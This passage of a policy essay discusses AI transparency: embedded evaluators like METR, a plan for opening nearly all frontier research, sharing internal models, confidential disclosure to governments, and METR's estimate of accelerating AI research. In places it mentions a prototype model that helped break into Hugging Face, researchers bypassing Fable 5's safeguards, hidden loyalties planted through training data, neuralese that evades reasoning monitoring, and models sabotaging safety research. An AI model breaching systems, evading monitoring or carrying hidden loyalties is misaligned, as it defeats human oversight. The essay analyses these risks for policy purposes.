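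Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks investigations like this are more useful at present than audits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants outsiders to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside researchers could judge the evaluators' work.

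For the Hugging Face incident, METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can now interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Nobody could do that with the heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic. Under the present terms, embedding evaluators in companies may give the public a better-informed judgment but not much more evidence.

An investigation also comes too late to prevent the harm and can't begin until somebody notices a problem, whereas an embedded team can look for problems earlier.

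### Whether the evaluators can stay independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given METR.

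METR's record partly answers the charge of bias. In March, it publicly reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents, and in May it criticized the company's February risk report. METR then published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report. Its policy is also to disclose any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. But on the August report, METR agreed both times that the risk was low, the conclusion Anthropic wanted. The harder test will come if METR ever decides that the risk is high and Anthropic should stop.

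Anthropic could respond to such a finding by ending the arrangement. Governments and customers would notice, which would embarrass the company, so the threat of a public exit gives METR some leverage. That leverage would be weakest in a close race, when the company would lose the most by stopping. Amodei's proposed law would remove this weakness if it prevented companies from expelling their evaluators.

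Evaluators depend on AI companies more for access than for money. Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But donors can't supply unreleased models, and METR uses the companies' free access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator on bad terms with every developer would struggle to do its job. Banking again offers a possible solution, since banks pay for the Comptroller's work through compulsory fees but can't choose their examiners.

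Few people can do this work, which is also a constraint. Putting a team of six in each of six developers would take 36 experts, and the companies are competing to hire the same people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a TechCrunch event that evaluators need expertise suited to the particular system, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Testing a model alone may not be enough, because a weaker model with better supporting software can outperform a stronger one. A team of six also cannot follow the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running in August, but it could test the software that monitors agents, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

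Giving outsiders access also creates more ways that thieves could get in. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Having evaluators work on the AI company's computers should reduce the risk, since less material has to leave the company.

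Nothing Anthropic has announced obliges METR to tell a government what it finds, and this is the most serious gap. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic can redact the details, so officials may not see the evidence when they decide whether to act. Most of the redactions are meant to keep secrets from competitors, which doesn't justify withholding those secrets from a regulator that can protect them. A law could require evaluators to report serious dangers, and the evidence for them, to the regulator in confidence.

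Employees might speak less freely to an evaluator who has to report to the government. Bank examiners face the same problem, and the law helps by making it a crime to lie to them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

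## The case for opening nearly all AI research

An embedded evaluator can read a company's records, but the public has to trust the evaluator's account of them. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published on July 9, 2026, recommends a deal between the US and China under which frontier developers would make nearly all their research public. The group calls this total research transparency. In its launch post, *AI 2040*, it described the proposal as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

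### The deal with China

*Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario, like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, but it describes what the group thinks people should do rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race toward superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government regulates its own companies and can check on the other's.

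Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the slowdown has to be reversible because the world would keep building computers during it. If the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He therefore wants the new data centers to be destroyed if the deal collapses. Each side could destroy the other's, knowing that the other would retaliate. The group calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

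The deal also has a time limit. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives the reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*: arms agreements often lapse, and as chips and methods improve, a dangerous model may eventually need so little hardware that anyone could hide it. He also assumes that each side cheats from the start. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, developers pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

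The authors give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Open research matters to the deal because the two countries would not agree on a full list of banned methods in advance. Instead, they would watch each other's research and object to whatever alarmed them. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job, and researchers around the world quickly notice. American regulators want a ban because they would learn little from testing a model before release if it could pick up new abilities afterward. Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents argue until both countries accept a ban. If the research had been secret, the Americans might not have known about the method.

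### Four degrees of openness

The group compared four arrangements. Under all four, each government could verify the deal without trusting the other, the weights of frontier models would be very hard to steal, and the public could keep using the models.

| Option | What leaves the research data center | Who sees the research | Guess at the share of algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, documentation and results; weights, but only to guarded centers that serve customers | Everyone | 67% |
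| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve; researchers going home; weights, as above | Researchers and auditors inside; the public sees redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights, as above | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | 14% |
| Halt to compute-heavy research | No new models or large experiments | Inspectors see how the chips are used, but not the algorithms | None given |

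The percentages are guesses. The group calls them very rough, says it has no security expertise, and would like people who do to make their own forecasts. If they are about right, filtered transparency protects 53% of algorithmic progress, and total transparency, which opens the research to everyone, protects 33%. That 20-percentage-point loss of secrecy is smaller than one might expect.

Filtered transparency leaks so much because researchers can memorize a better design for a model and take it home. RAND similarly argues in its framework for protecting AI methods that a company can keep its model weights in one place and guard them, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

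Algorithmic security would also prevent researchers and auditors from leaving or sending messages out. Detailed reports would stop, because someone could hide stolen data in them. Everyone outside would then depend on the auditors, with no good way to check their work.

A halt requires the least disclosure, because inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, but nobody has to explain an algorithm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement for such a halt. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while letting people keep using current AI. The AI Futures Project treats a halt as a separate plan, although its scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029.

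### How total transparency would work

Even total transparency leaves some things secret. Customers would keep much of their privacy, and nobody could look at a model's weights, including the researchers who trained it. The system would work like this:

1. Inference data centers run finished, approved models for customers. Anyone can send in a request, but only a verified answer from a model can come out. Training and experiments take place in separate research data centers. So does any work by AI systems on AI research, which the group considers the riskiest use.
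2. Companies still own and operate the research data centers, which sit together on guarded campuses. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, make sure that every company's machines keep logs.
3. The logs go into two databases. An opaque one holds the weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some settings, and no person can look at it directly. A transparent one holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people on the campus can use it directly.
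4. Outsiders can request information from the transparent database, or have an AI system search it and write them a report. They can also buy compute on the campus and run experiments on half-trained models, as the company's own researchers do.
5. Information can leave the campus at only about one megabyte per second. People bid for space in this channel, and a copy of whatever they take out goes into a free public database.

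New weights also have to reach the inference data centers, so they travel separately through a much faster channel.

The limit works because ideas take up much less space than models. At one megabyte per second, about 86 gigabytes can leave each day, enough for billions of words. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. A thief who controlled the whole channel could send that in under 12 days, while a thief with a thousandth of the channel would need about 32 years. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but for a model this size that is true only if the thief is restricted to a small share of the channel. The limit protects the weights only if nobody can send large amounts of disguised data. The auction and the public copies should help prevent this, since anyone could inspect what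 had left.

### Why the group prefers openness

The group fears bad regulation more than secret projects. An official who wants to know whether a training method is safe has to ask people who understand it, and most of them work for the company the official regulates. Rival companies would be better critics because they gain from pointing out each other's recklessness, but they all have an interest in light regulation. If the evidence were public, academics, nonprofits and courts could examine it too.

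In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) supports opening nearly all AI research because she has worked under the opposite conditions. For METR's risk report on four companies, her team had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but they couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When the team could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints.

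Cotra also thinks open research would make rules easier to enforce. Many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, but nobody has defined "too much". With open training records, rivals and other experts could see what a company had done and object if it broke the spirit of the rule.

Openness could also give companies less reason to race. Their methods are their main advantage, and under total transparency rivals could copy a new one immediately. The group gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in a form that people can't read. Neuralese could make models more capable, but people would no longer be able to spot trouble in a model's reasoning. Each company now has a reason to explore it in case a competitor gets there first. If all research were open, each could see that the others weren't trying it, and would gain little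 by starting. Under filtered transparency, a company that developed neuralese would keep more of the advantage and have a motive to persuade the auditors that the method was safe.

This argument is reasonable but probably overstated. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that whoever discovers a method still benefits from being first. Openness can also speed up research, because everyone can build on each discovery. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models with it. The plan relies on regulators to limit the pace of AI development, and on openness to make companies less eager to break those limits.

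Partial transparency could make a race worse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, discusses a game-theory paper about firms deciding whether to stop a dangerous race. If a firm can find out fairly quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. The rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. When detection becomes fast enough, stopping can become self-enforcing. This happens at intermediate levels of trust, and when trust is low the firms race to disaster anyway. This is only a model, but governments have reason not to assume that each small increase in transparency will calm a race.

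The group's other main argument is that openness would make it harder to abuse power. A company or government could secretly train an AI system to serve its own interests, then sell or lend it to people who trust it. Cotra worries about this with systems that governments and militaries depend on. A public record of every training step would make it much harder to add a hidden loyalty without leaving evidence. Auditors working in private might be too busy to notice one, or might share the bias. But total transparency would leave a gap, because some training data would stay in the opaque database, and training data is an obvious place to plant a hidden loyalty. Outsiders would need some way to search it, perhaps with an AI system that reports only what it finds.

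### What secret projects and lagging companies would gain

The group accepts that publishing new methods would help secret projects. Its main remedy is to have companies discover fewer new methods. During the deal, regulators would push companies to improve their models mostly by using more compute, which a hidden project can't copy. The estimates of what such a project could do are uncertain, though. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still quite unsure. A commenter there quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the US carries out the plan competently.

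More compute brings its own danger, because companies could switch it to AI research as soon as the rules broke down. The researcher Tom Davidson calls such compute "dry tinder". Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to deal with that danger, but it couldn't undo the publication of algorithms, even though the group wants the slowdown to be reversible. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* warned that people might use newly published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another thought that anyone this uncertain about the right policy should prefer one they can change later.

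The harm from openness depends partly on what rivals would learn anyway. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a change of view on this. Its author used to think that announcing AI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't, and cites the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet Union learned about while it was still secret from Congress.

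Lagging companies would catch up as well. The group counts this as a benefit because it is harder for anyone to seize power with AI when many companies in several countries have similar systems. But if the deal failed, dozens of companies might be close to superintelligence instead of a few, and all of them would have to agree to any new slowdown.

Openness might also discourage honest safety research. A test that shows a model lying embarrasses its developer, so if every result became public, companies might favor tests they expected their models to pass. The group lists this among the drawbacks, and notes that under filtered transparency only auditors and other companies would see the bad results. Outsiders with access to the models could partly make up for this by running such tests themselves, but a company's own staff often know best where to look for problems.

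### Whether anyone would agree to it

Leading companies would have to give up their most valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. The group expects both the companies and large parts of the US executive branch to object. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" and expects people will have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

China might not want the deal either. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the US about eight months ahead in AI models, but points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. China's leaders may not believe they need one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid being left behind. One of the plan's authors replied that the US would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

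The same critic thinks the deal is incomplete, because the two countries would put their economies at each other's mercy without agreeing on how to settle disputes, beyond having their presidents bargain and threaten. The author answered that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better structure. The critic also fears that governments could use the inference data centers to monitor most of what people do with AI. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of that use were private. That change seems sensible, since public oversight of AI research doesn't require reading customers' conversations.

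Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan suddenly gives the US as much control over its industry as China has, and makes China as open to auditors as the US is. Outside experts can tell a regulator what a company is doing, he adds, but they can't give the regulator the legal authority to act.

Timing may be the most immediate problem. Total transparency can't sensibly start before the deal, because if only the US published its companies' methods, China could use them and keep its own secret. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, but the group's November forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In the July interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo favored regulating American companies first, then inviting China to match the rules. He argued that Chinese progress builds largely on American progress,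 so a US slowdown would slow China too. One early rule could reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research.

### Sharing models instead of methods

A narrower idea, internal model transparency, would need only an ordinary US law. When a company started using a new model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at rival companies. It could keep its code, data and methods secret.

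Opening nearly all AI research is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage by building better research tools. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Astra made his team so much more productive that it moved some plans forward by six months.

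Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for teaching AI to do science. Today, Anthropic can use its coding model to help build a better science model, while Google DeepMind has to use weaker tools. Under the rule, Google DeepMind could combine Anthropic's model with its own data and might build the best science model. Anthropic would then have paid for a tool that benefited its rival more, so companies would have less reason to spend heavily on automating AI research and more reason to let someone else do it. The rule would also let rivals' safety teams test models that outsiders now never see, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

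Others would give the public access too. In his November essay, Amodei suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the company to release the model publicly at least 90 days before using it that way. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their research. Using a chart from METR's November report, he calculated that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index from late February to late September.

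Releasing a model publicly lets many more people look for faults, but it also gives criminals access to the model. Brinton's answer, given in his title, is that a model too dangerous to release is too dangerous to use for AI research. That is a good rule for a model that might sabotage its successor, but it is less convincing for one whose main danger is that it finds security flaws, since a company could use such a model with safeguards more safely than it could release it.

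Some version of this proposal might win support from people who otherwise disagree. The AI Futures Project's list of shorter-term policies includes narrowing the gap between internal and public models, and the otherwise critical *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises that item.

Internal model transparency could backfire. It would probably speed up AI progress at first, because lagging companies would get the leaders' tools. More companies would then have to agree to any later slowdown. Customers pay well for coding models, so companies would keep improving them anyway. A company might also give rivals a weakened version or charge more than they could afford, and US regulators currently lack the expertise to police this well.

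A US law would give American companies less reason to automate their research but leave Chinese developers free to do so. China might join a treaty with the same rule, since it would gain access to stronger American models. American officials would then have to check that each Chinese developer was offering the same model its own researchers used. They would also have to rule out a better model hidden elsewhere in the company, which is much harder.

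## The case for disclosing little

People who want less disclosure usually argue that rivals will copy what they read, that news of fast progress will make everyone race harder, or that officials will leak or misuse what they learn. Many add that if no agreement with China is coming, one-sided openness would help China and bring nothing in return. Almost nobody argues that AI companies should tell their own government nothing.

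### What rivals could copy

A research finding costs much more to discover than to copy. Suppose a company spends $2 billion testing 100 ideas at $20 million each, and three of them work. A rival that learns which three worked can repeat those experiments for $60 million without stealing any code.

Companies act on this argument even when they support transparency. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly for this reason, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity data would help competitors. Even the AI Futures Project expects most algorithms to leak under its plan for open research.

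American officials worry most about China. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Neither was talking about disclosure, but anyone who thinks the lead matters this much has good reason to oppose publishing the methods behind it.

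This is a strong argument against publishing methods, but a weak one against publishing most of the numbers a government would want. For example, if DeepSeek learns that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research, it still doesn't know how to reach 26% itself.

### How news of progress could speed up the race

Disclosing a number could still do harm by alarming people. If a company announced that AI had tripled the speed of its research, its rivals might cut back on safety testing to keep up, and foreign governments might start crash programs.

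*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. If the paper is right, a report that an American company was close to recursive self-improvement might provoke an attack as well as a race. But a government that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the worst and attack anyway. The paper also supports only some secrecy, recommending that states guard model weights closely but make their data centers more transparent.

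Fear of alarming investors is another reason for companies to keep quiet about danger. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September. A chief executive might then hesitate to publish evidence that would justify another fall.

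### The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Other critics worry about the officials who would receive the information. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". The best evidence for this worry is the US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026, although that evidence is less clear-cut than it first appears.

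The trouble began over access to Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic gave it to a small group of American companies so that they could fix their own systems before hackers attacked them. Anthropic later showed the government a list of 111 more organizations that would get access, and officials approved the list. Anthropic then told officials that about 50 others were getting access too. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, those organizations already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked.

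*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the list damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and protects classified systems, was already pushing for emergency export controls before the next models came out.

Anthropic released those models on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. The company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent on June 11. At least five other companies called officials.

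The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. That evening a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how good the reasons for the order were. Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control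 bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said it had not gone through interagency review, because none was required.

The timing still makes Amazon's report the most likely trigger, though information from Anthropic probably mattered as background. The list had damaged trust in the company, and its warnings about what Mythos-class models could do gave officials a reason to treat a small bypass as a serious threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

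A company could reasonably conclude from this that being candid with the government won't protect it. Anthropic had announced its plans to officials and let them test Fable's safeguards for weeks, and it still got only 90 minutes' notice. But telling the government less wouldn't have prevented the order, because Amazon would have made the same call. The list is even evidence that Anthropic should have disclosed more, sooner, since officials approved the organizations they heard about in advance and objected to the extra ones.

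That reasoning is weaker for research inside a company. Amazon could test Fable because Anthropic had released it. If a company automates its research with an unreleased model, no customer can report a problem, so a company that distrusts the government has a better chance of keeping the problem secret.

It is also hard to know when distrust is justified. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labeled it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history made it hard to tell whether the order was about safety or about crushing a company the government disliked. But dislike of one company can't be the whole explanation. Later in June, the administration pressured OpenAI into limiting its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had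 vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised officials more early access to its models and quick notice of serious attempts to bypass their safeguards. So the order got the government more information. But Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process. A company that shares information because of a threat may hand over only what officials request.

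### The cryptographic weaknesses

A few months later, companies had more success telling the government in confidence. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

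*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Google also took part, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. On December 2, the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics without these weaknesses. Officials had time to prepare the warning, and there is no sign that the methods leaked.

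This is the best recent example of a company telling its government about a dangerous discovery without telling its rivals, but it also had a drawback. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA has pushed back on reports of such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A company deciding whether to report a sudden jump in automated research should expect that it might be asked to pause too. That isn't necessarily a reason to stay silent, since the warning would be of little use to a government that could never ask for a pause.

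Everyone else learned very little. The government named neither the affected systems nor the discoveries (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published unrelated work on lattices, a kind of mathematics used in some of the new standards, and people confused the two. The companies only cleared this up on December 5, in their joint statement. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they speak, they risk losing access to the most important event in their field during their careers.

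Anthropic had handled less dangerous findings differently. In July it published detailed attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing made sense because outsiders could learn from the work and nobody could use it to break into a real system.

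### Making disclosure safer

The July and December cases suggest a compromise in which companies delay publication until the danger has passed. Publishing the cryptographic weaknesses will do much less harm once most organizations have moved to the new standards. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. AI research methods have no similar milestone, though they lose value as rivals discover them independently.

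Delaying reports to the government as well as the public would be dangerous. If progress accelerated as sharply as in Chan and colleagues' scenario, a report delayed by six months would leave out years' worth of progress. Companies that delay publication therefore need to send the government confidential reports immediately.

Companies can also publish results without methods, such as how much faster their research has become but not how they sped it up. This protects most of what a rival would want to copy, but it makes the claim harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this point about cryptography. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. For a subtler attack, a computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. If the company withholds both the code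 and the proof, outsiders have to take its word for the result.

Delaying disclosures or leaving out methods would do little about the fear that news of AI progress speeds up the race, since the results themselves are the alarming part. Combining several companies' figures doesn't help much either. It could hide which company was accelerating, but China would still learn that American AI research was accelerating.

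Confidential reports to the home government deal with that fear better, as long as they stay confidential. The James Madison Institute favors a similar approach, in which companies would quietly share with CAISI models that have new abilities, a few weeks before release and without any new law. But Anthropic did something close to this before June. Quiet sharing protects a company from its competitors but not from its government. It can even make misuse by officials easier, because outsiders can't tell whether they are treating companies equally. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that the June executive order calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, so outsiders can't check the test behind a decision.

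Legal protection is the best answer to misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's promise that no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure is a start, but the June order was issued under export control law, which a promise in a reporting law might not cover. The protection would have to bind every agency that receives the information. It would also have to stop officials from punishing a company for what it reports, while letting them act on a danger that the report reveals. If a company admits that its model is sabotaging safety research, officials should be able to stop the model, but not to use the admission to settle an unrelated dispute over a military contract.

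A law could make that distinction easier to enforce by requiring officials to give reasons, use published criteria and let the company appeal quickly. Anthropic asked for something like this in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But legal protection can't stop leaks, and a determined administration could still find another pretext.

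### When no agreement is in sight

The remaining objection is that openness is pointless if China won't reciprocate. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, experts thought a deal to slow down was unlikely. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) doubts that China would join a pause and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead. He also quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly continues could take the lead. Goldstein isn't arguing for secrecy, and he thinks Anthropic was right to raise the alarm. But if he is right about China, publishing American methods now would give up the lead and get nothing in return.

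Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times saw the American debate over slowing down as an attempt to contain China, so one-sided openness might not even earn goodwill.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that an agreement needs shared warning signs, enforceable brakes, and enough confidence on each side that the other is also constrained, but it doesn't need trust. One way to get that confidence would be to put American and Chinese inspectors inside companies, with access to internal messages and work logs, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes. People who fear copying would strongly oppose such intrusive access, and no amount of delay or aggregation would reassure them.

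The US government can prepare for an agreement without giving China anything yet. IFP wants it to use its existing AI talks with China to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, so that a deal is possible if leaders later want one. Meanwhile, American companies could report to their own government in confidence. The government could then trade some of that information for the same information about Chinese companies if talks succeeded, or keep it secret if they failed. The risk of giving China something for nothing is a good reason not to publish research methods before a deal, but it doesn't justify the US government remaining ignorant of what its own companies are doing.

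## Can the figures show how close self-improvement is?

A government that collected every figure the companies have would still need to work out whether AI was close to improving itself without people. The best attempt so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speedup in its own progress. The two companies' speedups may differ, or the figures may not measure what they seem to.

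### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It did receive their scores and the date when each model became available to most employees. Public release dates would have left out the period of internal use before each launch.

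Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a bug, has clear instructions and an answer that someone can grade, unlike deciding which research problem deserves a year's work.

### How test scores become a growth rate

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, the index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. In simplified form, the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ gets right is

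$$P_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks.

If $a_b$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The next four units of ability raise the score successively to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The growth rate is the slope of a line through the models on a chart of ability against date. If the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward, progress became 1.9 times as fast. That ratio is METR's main estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken literally, it means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it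 previously made in nearly two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumption about how difficulty was distributed among the tasks. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption about difficulty matters because the newest models are near the top of many tests. In the example above, going from 95% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. If the last few questions were only slightly harder than the rest, the newest models would deserve less credit.

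Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These internal models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

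When METR counted models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

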